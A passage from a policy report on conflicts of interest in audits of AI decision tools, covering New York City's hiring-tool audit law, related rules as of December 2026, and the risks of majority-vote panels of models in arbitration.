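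### Auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, cites strong evidence from other fields that auditors can lose their independence when the company they audit selects and pays them. The Gujarat experiment found this with pollution auditors. The best-documented AI example is New York City's hiring law, although that law concerns discrimination against applicants rather than disputes.

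Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or gives them high scores. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that falls below it.

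The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the result, but employers still choose and pay them. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people involved in these audits. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers had another of their own departments do early audits. Several interviewees argued that working closely with a client made the audit better, for example because they could first improve the client's data. That is a reasonable argument for hiring a consultant to prepare the data, but someone else can then do the audit.

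Access to data was also a problem. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and some were reluctant to hand it over. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". An auditor of a claims tool should therefore draw the sample from the full case records instead of accepting one from the insurer.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Some used invented applicants, and one of these took its scores from a random-number generator. Audits with invented applicants can't show how a tool treats real people. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked this information for most applicants, and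 the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

They also compared 13 reports from 2023 with the following year's and found that nearly all the employers and vendors had kept the same auditor. This doesn't prove that those auditors were lenient, since a familiar auditor also knows the system better. *Outsider Oversight* mentions a study of financial auditing that found few benefits from rotating the partner in charge, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change.

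Employers also have considerable control over what the public sees. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits for only 18. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer might reasonably fear that an unfavourable audit would help someone sue.

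The interviews are better evidence of selective publication than the impact ratios are. Only nine of the 386 ratios in that study were below 0.8, which might suggest that employers had hidden the bad results, but 53% of audits in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports on a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency enforcing the law had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

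Large audit firms may face another conflict of interest. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms appoint their own independent auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether a firm that also audits a platform's accounts would hesitate to publish a negative report on the platform's algorithms.

A regulator could assign auditors of AI decision aids at random from an approved list and pay them from a levy on deployers. Where no regulator has that power, a board with equal numbers of company and claimant representatives could do it. A second auditor should repeat some of the first auditor's work, as in Gujarat. Auditors would need a legal right to see the system prompt, the version history and the reviewers' changes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository, which would stop companies from replacing old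 audits with new ones at the same web address, as some did in New York. They also want each audit to identify the tool's version.

### The rules as of December 2026

California's publication rule, the source of many of the arbitration records discussed earlier, covers each consumer case that a private arbitration company has handled in the past five years. It doesn't require the company to report whether software drafted the award. It also doesn't cover an insurer's own decisions on claims, because they aren't arbitration.

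US federal law lets courts set aside an award for an arbitrator's "evident partiality". In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside an award because an arbitrator hadn't disclosed his business dealings with one of the parties. In *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), a federal appeals court did so because the arbitrator hadn't disclosed that he was a part-owner of the arbitration provider JAMS, which had handled 97 arbitrations for Monster in five years.

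The second decision recognises that an arbitrator may have an interest in the provider's repeat business, but it would be hard to apply to the AAA, a non-profit without owners. Both cases concern facts that the arbitrator knew and could have disclosed. An arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award may not know that a party does business with the software's vendor, and no court seems to have ruled on whether such a tie would matter.

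The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it helps courts to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, or when it is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Providers of these tools will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

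Even then, the Act won't require an outside audit of these tools, because providers can assess their own compliance. Its rules on training data focus on discrimination and harm to fundamental rights, so a provider could comply without testing for bias toward paying customers. The high-risk list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not software that values injury claims.

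The US rule closest to what decision aids need covers home valuation software. Mortgage lenders use this software to estimate what a house is worth, and a lender that wants to make a loan may prefer a high estimate. The rule, which six federal agencies issued and which took effect in October 2025, requires lenders to have controls meant to guard against manipulated data and avoid conflicts of interest. The controls must also include testing of random samples. However, lenders design the controls themselves and don't have to publish the results. The rule doesn't cover legal disputes or insurance claims.

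Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower one focused on transparency. They argue that disclosing a conflict of interest helps only people who can understand the disclosure and go elsewhere. Claimants usually can't, so disclosure would be useful mainly to regulators and lawyers.

### Panels of several models

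Ast and colleagues warn on the Wolters Kluwer blog that a company could name a favourable model in its standard contract. The panels they recommend could include dozens of models, since models are much cheaper than human arbitrators.

If all the models lean the same way, a majority vote can even strengthen that leaning. The table shows how often the claimant wins the vote in close disputes that the claimant should win, assuming each model independently has the same chance of finding for the claimant.

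| Models on the panel | Each model finds for the claimant 40% of the time | Each model finds for the claimant 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 51 | 7% | 93% |

Adding models to a panel therefore improves its decisions if the models are good and worsens them if they are tilted. Real models tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so adding more would change the results less than the table suggests either way. Before relying on a panel, a forum should have experts blindly re-decide a sample of the panel's cases.

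If the company chooses the panel of models, it can pilot different combinations and pick the one that favours it most, just as it would with single models. A neutral body can prevent this by drawing the panel at random from an approved list.

Random selection doesn't protect against a tilt in the material that all the models share. If a company's staff leave out a document, no model on the panel will see it, and a strict rule in a common system prompt will affect every vote. A forum could send cases where the models disagree to a human arbitrator, but a shared tilt may produce unanimous decisions that nobody thinks to check.
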